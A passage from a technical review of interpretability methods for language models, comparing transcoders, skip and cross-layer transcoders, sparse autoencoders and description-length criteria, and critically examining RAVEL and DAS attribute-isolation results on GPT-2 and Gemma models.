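The formula covers only the direct path between two latents at the same token. Tracing effects through attention or intermediate latents requires further steps, for which the paper holds the attention pattern fixed. The paper also treats the normalisation before each layer as multiplication by a constant. A large weight doesn't show that the model uses a connection, because the two latents may never be active on the same text.

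Even so, the weights can be informative. Replacing $d_i$ with the model's token embeddings in the same calculation shows which tokens directly activate a latent. For one latent of GPT-2 small's first MLP, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

### A linear path around the latents

When a transcoder has $k$ active latents, a small change in its input can change its output in at most $k$ directions, one per latent. An MLP has no such limit. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore add a linear path that bypasses the latents:

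$$f(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - f(x) \rVert_2^2 .$$

The loss needs no sparsity penalty, as in a TopK SAE. $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ start at zero and the bias starts at the MLP's average output, so at first this skip transcoder predicts that average for every input.

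The linear path adds few weights. In Gemma-2 2B it adds 5.3 million to the 604 million in the encoder and decoder of a dictionary with 131,072 latents. It also keeps the weights between latents in different layers fixed across inputs, since the effect of latent $i$ on latent $j$ through the linear path of a layer between them is $z_i\,(e_j \cdot W_{\text{skip}}\,d_i)$. But $W_{\text{skip}}$ is a dense matrix in which every input coordinate can affect every output coordinate, and no latents explain what it computes. A skip transcoder can therefore have a smaller error than a plain one even if its latents explain less.

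### One latent for several layers

If several MLPs in a row strengthen the same feature, separate transcoders need a latent for it in each layer. Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, can use a single latent instead. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output there and at every later layer. The prediction for layer $m$, and the loss, are

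$$\hat{y}^{(m)} = \sum_{\ell \le m} W_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell \to m)} z^{(\ell)} + b^{(m)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert y^{(m)} - \hat{y}^{(m)} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell S\big(z^{(\ell)}\big),$$

where $y^{(m)}$ is the true MLP output and $S$ is a penalty on active latents.

All layers of a cross-layer transcoder have to train together, and the number of decoders grows with the square of the model's depth. A model with 26 layers needs $26 + 25 + \dots + 1 = 351$ decoders. A public cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2 2B has only 16,384 latents per layer, but by this count its decoders have about 13 billion weights, several times as many as the model itself. The loss rewards good predictions at each layer regardless of how the transcoder produces them, which makes the shortcuts in the toy Boolean model possible.

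### Why comparisons with SAEs disagree

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* compares transcoders with SAEs for MLP outputs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. At equal L0, the transcoders raised the model's cross-entropy no more than the SAEs did, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. In 2024, however, Gemma Scope's developers reported that transcoders damaged Gemma-2 2B's predictions more than SAEs did.

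Paulo and colleagues found that the answer depends on the linear path. They trained TopK dictionaries on 8 billion tokens and measured how much each raised cross-entropy, in per cent:

| Model (active latents) | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (32) | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M (64) | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M (32) | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2 1B (32) | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
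| Gemma-2 2B (32) | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

The skip transcoder did best every time, but the plain transcoder did worse than the SAE in both cases where it was tested. The result for Gemma-2 2B includes a skip transcoder but no plain one, so it doesn't contradict Gemma Scope's.

These studies all have the dictionary predict the MLP's output and measure the damage to next-token prediction, so neither the target nor this metric can explain the disagreement. The training differed more. The first comparison used only 60 million tokens and a ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty. It also used a learning rate chosen in a search over transcoders for both kinds of dictionary, which the paper acknowledges may have disadvantaged the SAEs. Perhaps SAEs overtake plain transcoders once both are well trained, which would make sense because an SAE receives as input the MLP output it has to predict. However, the plain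 transcoder for Pythia-160M did worse with 64 active latents than with 32. More active latents should help, so something may have gone wrong in its training.

The type of MLP could also matter. Gemma-2 and Llama use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two functions of the input, and a sum of sparse latents may approximate these products less well. But gating can't explain the results for Pythia-160M, whose MLPs are ungated.

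The most controlled comparison comes from image generation. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trained SAEs and transcoders with the same architecture and training set-up at three depths of a diffusion model. The only difference was that the SAEs received the MLP's output and the transcoders received its input. The transcoders, which had no linear path, matched the SAEs or did slightly better. This result may not hold for language models, but it suggests that predicting the MLP's output from its input need not reduce accuracy.

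The evidence on interpretability has a different weakness, which is that the SAEs encode the MLP's output while the transcoders encode its input. Paulo and colleagues ran an automated interpretability test on about 500 latents per dictionary, using Llama 3.1 70B to write the descriptions and make the predictions. On Pythia-160M with 32 active latents, accuracy was 70% for the SAE, 79% for the plain transcoder and 81% for the skip transcoder. On Gemma-2 2B, it was 76% for the SAE and 80% for the skip transcoder. But a description of when a latent is active depends entirely on what the encoder takes as input, so the transcoders may have scored higher simply because features are easier to describe before the MLP than after it.

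The earlier paper removed this difference by comparing a transcoder in Pythia-410M with an SAE trained on the MLP's inputs. A human rater who didn't know which dictionary each latent came from judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents interpretable. With samples this small, that gap could easily be due to chance. Any improvement in interpretability from the transcoder objective itself may be much smaller than the automated scores suggest.

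MIB compares SAEs with DAS in the residual stream, but none of these comparisons includes a residual-stream SAE. Swapping a transcoder's latents changes only what one MLP adds to the stream and leaves in place any information about a city's country that earlier layers wrote. A low score on such a test could therefore reflect the transcoder's location more than the quality of its latents.

### Latents that copy MLP neurons

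An MLP neuron is one of the units between the MLP's two matrix multiplications, not a coordinate of the residual stream as in the neuron baseline. In a gated MLP, neuron $i$ has the value

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w^{\text{up}}_i \cdot x,$$

where $\sigma$ is close to zero for very negative numbers and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that a strongly active neuron responds mainly to the direction $w^{\text{up}}_i + w^{\text{gate}}_i$ if its value is positive and $w^{\text{up}}_i - w^{\text{gate}}_i$ if it is negative. They therefore treat each neuron as two features, each with an encoder and a decoder direction, and count a latent as a copy if both its directions have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B typically have a similarity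 of about 0.02.

They applied this test to 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, copies made up 8.9% of the dictionary's latents at the lower threshold but produced 63.8% of all activations. In Gemma 3 27B, copies made up 37.1% of the dictionary and produced 82.8% of activations. At the higher threshold, copies produced between 14% and 59% of activations, averaged over the second half of each model's layers. Copies were mostly rarer in early layers.

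Retraining with a different random seed gives some idea of which latents reflect something in the MLP. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a TopK transcoder with 32,000 latents had 9,800 that closely matched a latent from another run, and 7,600 of these were copies of neurons. With a million latents, only 22,000 had a match, about as many as the layer's 20,480 sign-split neurons, and roughly half were copies. This fits the suggestion that transcoders reliably find mainly neurons, but the result depends on the encoder. With a JumpReLU encoder, which zeroes activations below a learned threshold, about 67,000 of 262,000 latents had a match, and only 13,000 latents were copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know what the remaining stable latents represent.

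The training loss also constrains the encoder directions surprisingly little. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoders at neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of latents whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner. Two transcoders, like two SAEs, can therefore reach the same loss with very different latents.

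SAEs also copy neurons. In an SAE for the same layer's outputs, copies by a looser definition (a similarity above 0.5) produced 19% of activations. Transcoders find some things that the neurons lack, such as common word pairs like "public health". Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 pairs on the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they picked the single best transcoder latent and the single best neuron, then checked whether the text that activated each one most contained the pair. It did for 75.6% of pairs with the transcoder and for none with neurons. However, a plain TopK transcoder for Qwen 3 4B reached only 2.6%, so this advantage depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained.

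Removing latents gives more direct evidence about which ones the model needs. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1 8B to 28 neurons of one MLP, which write into a 16-dimensional subspace found with DAS. In a public transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski identified 87 latents that write into the same subspace. Subtracting the contributions of all 87 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, while zeroing the 28 neurons lowered it to 23.6%. Removing only the 24 latents that resemble the neurons less had no noticeable effect, so they consider these artefacts of incomplete training. But removing only the other 63 left accuracy at 75.2%, so the 24 seem to matter a great deal once the other 63 are removed.

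If copied neurons account for so much of a transcoder's performance, the neurons themselves might serve as the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and passed the result through a trained linear map. In every model they tested, this replacement had a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, but a larger reconstruction error. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. However, the comparison favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly on KL divergence and the transcoders had no such map. Karvonen's similar map also improved SAEs, so a fair test would give the transcoders one too.

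### Same outputs, different derivatives

A transcoder could reproduce an MLP's outputs on every text and still respond differently to an intervention. Suppose two coordinates of the MLP's input, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal on real text. If the MLP outputs $x_1$ and the transcoder outputs $x_2$, the error is zero. But if an experimenter changes $x_1$ from 3 to 1 and leaves $x_2$ alone, the MLP's output falls to 1 while the transcoder's stays at 3. Interchange interventions can create combinations like this that don't occur on real text, as with the city in both Japan and Europe.

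A transcoder can have small errors on real text and still respond wrongly to a small change in its input. Similarly, a staircase with steps of height 0.01 can stay within 0.005 of a straight line, yet it is flat almost everywhere while the line has a constant slope. A transcoder could resemble the staircase if it uses separate latents for many similar cases.

To look for such differences, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives of each output coordinate with respect to each input coordinate. With the set $A(x)$ of active latents held fixed, a transcoder's Jacobian is

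$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{i \in A(x)} d_i\, e_i^{\top},$$

where $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder and decoder directions of latent $i$. They scored its agreement with the MLP's Jacobian by the cosine similarity of the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

$$\cos(J_{\text{TC}}, J_{\text{MLP}}) = \frac{\sum_{a,b} (J_{\text{TC}})_{ab}\,(J_{\text{MLP}})_{ab}}{\lVert J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F\, \lVert J_{\text{MLP}} \rVert_F}.$$

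The test covered six transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, on 64 passages of 128 tokens. The baseline kept the MLP's most active neurons at each token, as many as the transcoder had active latents, and removed the rest.

In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than these neurons. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The latents that copy MLP neurons scored the same on their own, while the other latents together scored about 0.05. So the latents that aren't copies add almost nothing to the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's derivatives.

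The neurons have a built-in advantage here, because the terms kept in their Jacobian are exact terms of the MLP's true Jacobian. The transcoder's latents have to approximate those terms, and its training loss does not measure errors in the derivatives. A skip transcoder might do better, because its linear path adds a fixed matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ to its Jacobian, which could match the part of the MLP's Jacobian that is the same for all tokens.

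The cosine also counts every input direction equally, as squared error does. In the example with two equal coordinates, the Jacobians are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so their cosine is zero, yet the MLP and the transcoder respond identically to any change that keeps the coordinates equal. They therefore agree when an intervention replaces the whole input with that of another real text, but disagree when it swaps only one coordinate. A low Jacobian score indicates that errors are possible, but it doesn't measure how often they would occur in interchange interventions.

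## Does choosing the shortest description find better units?

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposed choosing the SAE that describes activations in the fewest bits. This rules out some bad dictionaries that a sparsity penalty would favour, such as one that memorises its data. However, nobody appears to have published a RAVEL, MIB or circuit score for a dictionary chosen this way. There is also reason to expect the criterion to merge variables that often occur together, because it does not depend on how later layers use them.

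### Counting the bits

The minimum description length (MDL) principle treats an explanation of some data as a way to compress it. Suppose a sender wants to transmit activation vectors to a receiver. The sender first transmits the decoder, then the latents for each token, and then whatever the receiver needs to correct the reconstruction:

$$\text{total bits} = \text{decoder} + \sum_{\text{tokens}} \big(\text{bits for } z + \text{bits for } x - \hat{x}\big).$$

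The best explanation is the one with the smallest total. Ayonrinde and colleagues simplify the sum in two ways. They set a tolerance for the loss and compare only SAEs that meet it, so they don't count corrections. They also ignore the decoder, because its cost per token becomes tiny when one decoder serves a very large dataset. With $L_0$ active latents out of $D$, and $B$ bits for each value, this leaves at most about

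$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits per token, since it takes $\log_2 D$ bits to name one latent out of $D$. If some latents are active more often than others, the sender can save bits by giving them shorter names.

To apply the criterion, a researcher trains many SAEs of different widths and sparsities, keeps those within the tolerance, rounds their activations as coarsely as the tolerance allows, and picks the one with the shortest code. Training still uses the ordinary loss. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding code length to the loss but leave this for future work.

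They don't consider a short description enough to make a dictionary interpretable, so they also require each latent to add its own vector to the reconstruction, regardless of which other latents are active. A nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but nobody could then interpret one latent without knowing the values of the others.

### Three codes for the same vectors

Suppose a sender has to transmit a million activation vectors. Each vector has 16 coordinates and is the sum of three out of 64 features, each scaled by its own strength. Each coordinate takes 4 bits to state, and so does each strength.

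- A dense code sends the 16 coordinates directly, at $16 \times 4 = 64$ bits per token.
- A sparse code names three latents out of 64, at 6 bits each, and gives their values, at 4 bits each. That makes $3 \times (6 + 4) = 30$ bits.
- A code with one latent per input only has to name one latent out of a million, which takes 20 bits. It needs no value, because each latent stands for one exact vector.

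The code with one latent per input is the shortest if the decoder is left out, but the sparse code is shorter once it is included. The sparse code's decoder has 64 directions of 64 bits each, which adds 0.004 bits per token when spread over a million tokens. The code with one latent per input needs about as many directions as there are tokens, because over 170 million different vectors are possible and few will repeat in a sample of a million. Its decoder therefore adds 64 bits per token, for a total of 84. The sparse code avoids this because it can reuse its directions in new combinations.

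Ayonrinde and colleagues make a similar comparison for GPT-2 small, with 7 bits per value. Their figures come from the formula rather than an experiment.

| Code | Active latents | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation vector | – | – | 5,376 |
| Public SAE at layer 8 | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One latent per 128-token sequence | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 13,993 |

The last figure is too high. The formula in *Interpretability as Compression* gives $7 + 128 \log_2 50{,}257 \approx 2{,}006$ bits. When a reader questioned the figure on the paper's forum version, the reply explained that the calculation had multiplied by the 7 bits instead of adding them, and that about 2,000 bits is still more than 1,405.

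I don't think this justifies the comparison, because almost none of those sequences ever occur in real text. GPT-2's cross-entropy of 3.139, mentioned earlier, is about 4.5 bits per token, so a sender who gave likely sequences shorter names would need only around 580 bits for 128 tokens, well below the SAE's 1,405. As in the toy example, the decoder makes this code's total description long, and the GPT-2 calculation leaves the decoder out.

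The comparison with the raw vector is also uneven, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance while the raw vector loses nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this is slightly unfair, but they may understate the problem. If the coordinates were independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an ideal dense code could reach the same 7% error with $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1/0.07) \approx 1.9$ bits per coordinate, or about 1,470 bits in total. Unequal variances would reduce this further. The SAE's figure is also an upper bound, so it is unclear which code is shorter at equal error.

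### Dictionary width and handwritten digits

They trained SAEs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and compared those that reached the same mean squared error on test images, 0.0150. About 5 bits per active value were enough to keep the error almost unchanged.

Narrow dictionaries had latents for small fragments of digits. Many were active per image, and stating their values took up most of the description. Very wide dictionaries had few active latents but needed more bits to identify them, and their latents looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, with latents for longer pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging, because most people would choose strokes as the natural parts of a digit. But that judgement rests on how the latents look, and their causal faithfulness could not be tested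 because there was no computation downstream of them.

For language models, the criterion penalizes wide dictionaries only mildly, because doubling the width $D$ adds one bit per active latent. In the GPT-2 example, a dictionary of 50,000 latents has a shorter code than one of 25,000 if it reaches the same error with 62 active latents instead of 65. Even a dictionary of 16 million latents would have a shorter code than the 25,000-latent one if it reached that error with 45. Over this range, the criterion is not very different from counting active latents.

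### When to split a feature

Wider SAEs often replace one latent with several narrower ones. Some splits capture a new distinction, but others only reduce L0. Ayonrinde and colleagues show the difference with two binary features, A and B. One dictionary has a latent for each feature and activates both when both features are present. A split dictionary has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, so at most one is active at a time. The two dictionaries reconstruct equally well, but the split one always has the lower L0.

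The description length depends on how often the features coincide. Stating whether a latent with probability $p$ is active takes on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of tokens.

| Both present on | L0, two latents | L0, split | Bits, two latents | Bits, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
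| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

For independent features, the description is shorter without splitting, so choosing the shortest description avoids the split that a sparsity penalty would wrongly favour. If the features usually occur together, both criteria favour the split dictionary. With these frequencies, the split dictionary starts to give the shorter description at a correlation of only about 0.16.

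Features can also be nested. For example, every bird is an animal. A conventional SAE reduces L0 by using separate latents for "bird" and "animal other than a bird". A shorter code first records whether an animal is present and then, only if one is, whether it is a bird. If animals appear on 10% of tokens and half of them are birds, the nested code takes 0.569 bits per token, compared with 0.573 for the separate latents. The saving is small here, and the nested code requires an encoder and decoder built with the same hierarchy, but it keeps a latent for animals in general.

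### Units with more than one dimension

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use a fuller bit count to ask whether a unit should be a single direction. Their dictionaries group directions into blocks, and activating a block makes all its directions available. Their count covers the bits needed to name the active blocks, state the values inside them, correct the error and transmit the dictionary.

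Identifying directions in blocks takes fewer bits than identifying them individually. Choosing 16 of 8,192 blocks of three directions takes about 164 bits, while choosing 48 of 24,576 individual directions takes about 497. Larger blocks also leave less error, but they need more values. In DINOv3, a vision model, the total description length was usually lowest for blocks of two to four dimensions. One of the three designs sometimes did best with single directions, and Fel and colleagues trust the overall trend more than any exact block size.

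They also tested whether such blocks recover the right units, using synthetic data made by adding known shapes such as circles and spheres. Their three block designs explained 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE, which broke the shapes into pieces. The synthetic data matched the block designs' assumptions, so this result shows how well they work when those assumptions hold.

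Blocks matter for the comparison with DAS because DAS also swaps a subspace of several dimensions. If a variable occupies three dimensions, a dictionary with a block for it could transplant the whole variable by swapping one unit. Fel and colleagues' description lengths come only from the vision model, so they don't show whether a language model stores facts such as a city's country in blocks.

### A short code can merge separate causes

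The description length does not depend on how later layers use the latents. If A and B always occur together, describing them takes 0.469 bits with one merged latent and 0.938 bits with two separate latents. The merged latent gives the shorter description even if later layers use A to answer one question and B to answer another. Swapping it would change both answers, which lowers the RAVEL score when only one should change, as with a country and its continent.

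Even when A and B only partly overlap, the split dictionary can make it impossible to change one without the other. Suppose the base input contains both A and B, and the source input contains neither. Transplanting only A should remove A and keep B. With separate latents for A and B, swapping the latent for A does this. In the split dictionary, the only active latent represents A and B together, so swapping it also removes B, and not swapping it keeps A. No mask over these latents removes only A, although DAS could still find the direction for A.

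Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, derive a similar result for dictionaries with a limit on active latents. Their example has three concepts but only two latents, which may both be active. The dictionary can cover concepts $j$ and $k$ separately, or replace the latent for $j$ with one that writes $i$ and $j$ together. Merging gives a smaller squared error exactly when $i$ is present in more than half the cases where $j$ is. This can happen even if the two are statistically independent, if $i$ is common enough. The proof assumes perpendicular concepts that are either on or off. It counts active latents instead of bits, but concepts merge for the same reason, which is that one latent adds less to the total than two.

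Description length can also fail to distinguish dictionaries that differ greatly in causal usefulness. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 SAEs on steering an astronomy model. Thirteen did worse than the difference between two average activations, and reconstruction quality did not predict which SAEs would do better. At three dictionary widths, the test included SAEs that differed only in their random seed. The formula above gives those SAEs identical code lengths, yet their steering results varied by more than the advantage one might claim for SAEs. A code length based on each latent's actual frequency could differ between seeds, but the paper doesn't test whether it would pick the better SAE.

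### Measuring the errors at the output

The obvious remedy is to measure the dictionary's errors in the model's predictions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) sets out two related problems. In one, a network layer has to transmit as little information as possible while keeping the error on its task below a limit. In the other, an SAE has to keep its latents sparse while limiting its reconstruction error. Combining the SAE's code with the layer's error measure gives

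$$\text{minimise the bits for } z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL} \le \varepsilon .$$

Ayonrinde and colleagues already allow something close to this, since their tolerance can apply to cross-entropy as well as squared error. In the earlier example with one latent, the ignored coordinate $u$ and the decisive coordinate $v$ each take one bit to state, so the choice between them depends only on the tolerance. A tight tolerance on squared error selects $u$, and a tight one on KL divergence selects $v$.

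One could also express the output loss in bits and add it to the code length. KL divergence divided by $\ln 2$ is the number of extra bits needed to transmit a token drawn from the original model's predictions using a code based on the altered ones. But a plain sum would favour sending no latents. Identifying a GPT-2 token without any prediction takes only 15.6 bits, so no description of the activations could save more than that per token. The SAE's description takes over a thousand. The output loss would therefore need either a large weight, which someone would have to choose, or a fixed tolerance as above.

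If a description only has to keep cross-entropy within a tolerance, end-to-end SAEs already have much shorter codes than local ones. For Braun and colleagues' matched SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2, at 7 bits per value, the code takes about 1,560 bits for the local SAE and 620 for the one trained only on KL divergence. But end-to-end SAEs scored below raw neurons on RAVEL in Chaudhary and Geiger's tests, so a short code for a given output loss doesn't guarantee that latents isolate attributes. Choosing the shortest code also wouldn't prevent latents from merging variables, because two variables that always coincide in the training text can share a latent without changing any prediction on that text.

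### The nearest thing to a direct test

The closest published result comes from BeFOND, the method in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. Its latents are either on or off, and its loss, called variational free energy, is

$$\mathcal{F} = -\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q$ gives the probability that each latent is on for a given activation vector, and $p(z)$ describes how often each is on in general. With $\beta = 1$, the objective can be read as a description length. The KL term is the length needed to state the latents, which is greater when a rare latent is on, and the other term is the length needed to correct the reconstruction. This is an interpretation, since the paper presents BeFOND as a method for better inference and learning.

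On layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, BeFOND scored higher on RAVEL than every SAE it was compared with, and kept improving as the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while the others mostly levelled off. But this doesn't show that choosing the shortest description helped, because BeFOND also replaces the encoder with a repeated calculation in which overlapping latents compete to explain each vector, and uses a different rule for updating the dictionary. A direct test would keep the architecture and optimiser fixed, select one SAE by description length and another by L0 at the same error, and compare their RAVEL scores.

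## Do the new objectives isolate attributes better?

Training on output loss has not reliably helped dictionaries isolate attributes. Chaudhary and Geiger tested two end-to-end SAEs on facts about cities in GPT-2 small. Both scored higher than a standard SAE at one layer and much lower at another, and neither matched raw neurons. In a more controlled comparison on Gemma-2 2B, Karvonen found that end-to-end SAEs scored lower on RAVEL than SAEs trained on squared error. By contrast, a method whose objective does not use the model's output came close to DAS on several attributes.

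### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small does poorly on geography, so Chaudhary and Geiger began each prompt with five worked examples, such as "Toronto is a city in the country of Canada". They kept only cities that had single-token names and for which the model then gave the correct country and continent. This left 40 cities, or 1,600 pairs of base and source for each of the two attributes. They used 70% of the swaps for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

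Each swap targets one attribute, and the score is the average accuracy on the country prompt and the continent prompt. All swaps take place in the residual stream at the city token. A mask selects which neurons or latents to swap, and DAS trains the mask and the rotation together.

The four SAEs were already public. They are a standard ReLU SAE trained by Joseph Bloom, a TopK SAE from OpenAI, and two end-to-end SAEs from Braun and colleagues, one KL-only and one later-layer.

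| Features swapped | Country, layer 1 | Continent, layer 1 | Country, layer 5 | Continent, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| TopK SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Standard SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| KL-only SAE | 54 | 52 | 44 | 40 |
| Later-layer SAE | 59 | 57 | 44 | 39 |

On country at layer 1, the KL-only SAE closes $(54-43)/(94-43) = 22\%$ of the gap between the standard SAE and DAS, and the later-layer SAE closes 31%. At layer 5, both widen the gap by $(64-44)/(94-64) = 67\%$. The results for continent are similar. The two SAEs close 14% and 24% of the gap at layer 1 and widen it by about 65% and 68% at layer 5.

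The TopK SAE closes 59% of the country gap at layer 1 and 20% at layer 5, although its training loss doesn't measure the model's output. Neurons close 55% and 30% at the same layers. So even at the layer where output loss seemed to help, using a different encoder or no dictionary worked better.

### A score of 70 without any isolation

Neurons score about 70, but they probably don't isolate the attributes at all. The masks apparently learned to swap most of the neurons for country and few of them for continent. At layer 1, the country mask swapped 89% of the neurons. The model then gave the source's country 96% of the time, but kept the base's continent only 46% of the time. The continent mask swapped 12% of the neurons, which left the country correct 97% of the time but produced the source's continent only 48% of the time.

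Swapping the whole vector and leaving it alone both get many continent answers right by luck, because cities such as Paris and London share a continent. If about 46% of the city pairs do, a full swap would score about $(100+46)/2 = 73$ on country, and no swap would score about the same on continent. Compared with this estimate, only DAS clearly separates the two attributes. The TopK SAE's accuracies after a country swap (95 for country and 51 for continent) are close to what a full swap would give.

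The end-to-end SAEs therefore improved on the standard SAE only within a range where every score is worse than that of a full swap. Their advantage at layer 1 also came from one kind of prompt:

| Accuracy at layer 1 | Standard | KL-only | Later-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country swap: country changes | 49 | 84 | 86 |
| Country swap: continent stays | 36 | 24 | 33 |
| Continent swap: country stays | 52 | 81 | 82 |
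| Continent swap: continent changes | 37 | 24 | 32 |

A dictionary that separated country from continent better should do better on both kinds of prompt. The end-to-end SAEs did better on country prompts and worse on continent prompts, whichever attribute the experimenter swapped. This suggests that they did less damage to the model's answers about countries, but it is weak evidence about whether they represent the two attributes separately.

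### Damage from the reconstruction

A mask that swaps every latent is always an option, so if an SAE scores far below 73, either the SAE has damaged the model's answers or its mask was badly trained. To measure the damage, Chaudhary and Geiger decoded each city's own latents without swapping any, and checked how often the model still answered correctly.

| Knowledge kept (%) | Country, layer 1 | Continent, layer 1 | Country, layer 5 | Continent, layer 5 |
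|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 95 | 95 | 88 | 90 |
| Standard SAE | 56 | 47 | 77 | 86 |
| KL-only SAE | 67 | 35 | 84 | 76 |
| Later-layer SAE | 1 | 0 | 83 | 61 |

At layer 1, the standard SAE destroys about half of the model's knowledge of these cities, so it is a weak baseline. The KL-only SAE keeps more country answers and fewer continent answers, the same pattern as in its scores after a swap. The 22% gap closure at that layer probably reflects differences in damage more than differences in isolation.

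The figures for the later-layer SAE at layer 1 are hard to reconcile. With its reconstruction in place, the model gets almost no countries right, yet after a country swap it gives the right country 86% of the time. Swapping every latent is equivalent to using the source city's reconstruction, which should fail just as badly. Either one figure is wrong or the two tests decoded the latents differently, so I would not rely on this SAE's gap closure of 31%.

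At layer 5, reconstruction damage explains less. The end-to-end SAEs keep slightly more of the country answers than the standard SAE, but after a country swap the model gives the right country only 66% of the time with them, compared with 79% with the standard SAE. Mixing latents from two cities seems to harm the end-to-end SAEs more. This may be because output loss rewards combinations of latents that occur in real text, and a mixture of Paris and Tokyo latents doesn't occur there. Chaudhary and Geiger still see weak evidence for the end-to-end objective here, since these SAEs preserve a fair amount of knowledge despite much larger reconstruction errors.

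### What else differed between the dictionaries

The four SAEs come from three groups, which chose different encoders, widths, training data and levels of sparsity. Chaudhary and Geiger don't report the widths or the data. At layer 1, the standard SAE had 1.4% of its latents active, compared with 2.7% for the later-layer SAE and 3.3% for the KL-only SAE. Denser dictionaries tend to do better on RAVEL, so this difference could have favoured the end-to-end SAEs. Each objective also has only one dictionary per layer, with no second random seed.

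Some of the paper's labels are also inconsistent. According to the appendix, the main table for layer 5 swaps the reconstruction errors of the two end-to-end columns. The tables above follow the appendix. The swap hardly affects the comparison of isolation scores, because the two SAEs are within a point of each other. In the main table for layer 1, the reconstruction errors for these SAEs on continent prompts are copied from layer 5.

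DAS may have had an advantage too. The test swaps use new pairs, but the cities in them also appear in training. Chaudhary and Geiger chose this design to give the SAEs the best chance, but it may have helped DAS more, because DAS learns the directions themselves. GPT-2's activation vectors have 768 coordinates, so a linear function can usually assign any values to 40 different cities. A rotation could therefore fit these cities and fail on others. It would still have to produce vectors that the frozen later layers can use, which limits how much it can memorise, but DAS's score of 94 may be somewhat too high.

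### A controlled comparison in Gemma-2 2B

Karvonen's experiments avoid most of these problems because the SAEs he compares share an architecture and a model. He scored them with SAEBench's version of RAVEL. In one experiment, he applied his short fine-tune to SAEBench's dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents, this time on 15 million tokens.

RAVEL scores rose for ReLU SAEs, which substantially narrowed their gap to SAEBench's supervised rotation. Scores for TopK SAEs fell slightly, widening the gap, but small changes on these metrics may be noise.

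Karvonen suggests two reasons why ReLU SAEs might benefit more. They reconstruct activations much less accurately to begin with, which could lower their scores on other tests. They also suffer from shrinkage, which may lead them to learn less faithful latents, leaving more for a loss based on the model's predictions to correct.

Both explanations are plausible, but they have different implications for the comparison with DAS. SAEBench leaves out the reconstruction error when it swaps latents, so a more accurate reconstruction can raise the score by doing less damage to the activations, even if the latents represent the same things as before. Running the same dictionaries through MIB, which adds the base's error back, would be an easy way to test this. Most of the gain should disappear if it came from better reconstruction, but it should remain if fine-tuning improved the latents.

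A change in sparsity is a less likely explanation. Fine-tuning mostly preserved the number of active latents, but this number drifted somewhat in the ReLU SAEs. Karvonen therefore raised or lowered the sparsity penalty by 0.1% at each step to bring the number back to its target.

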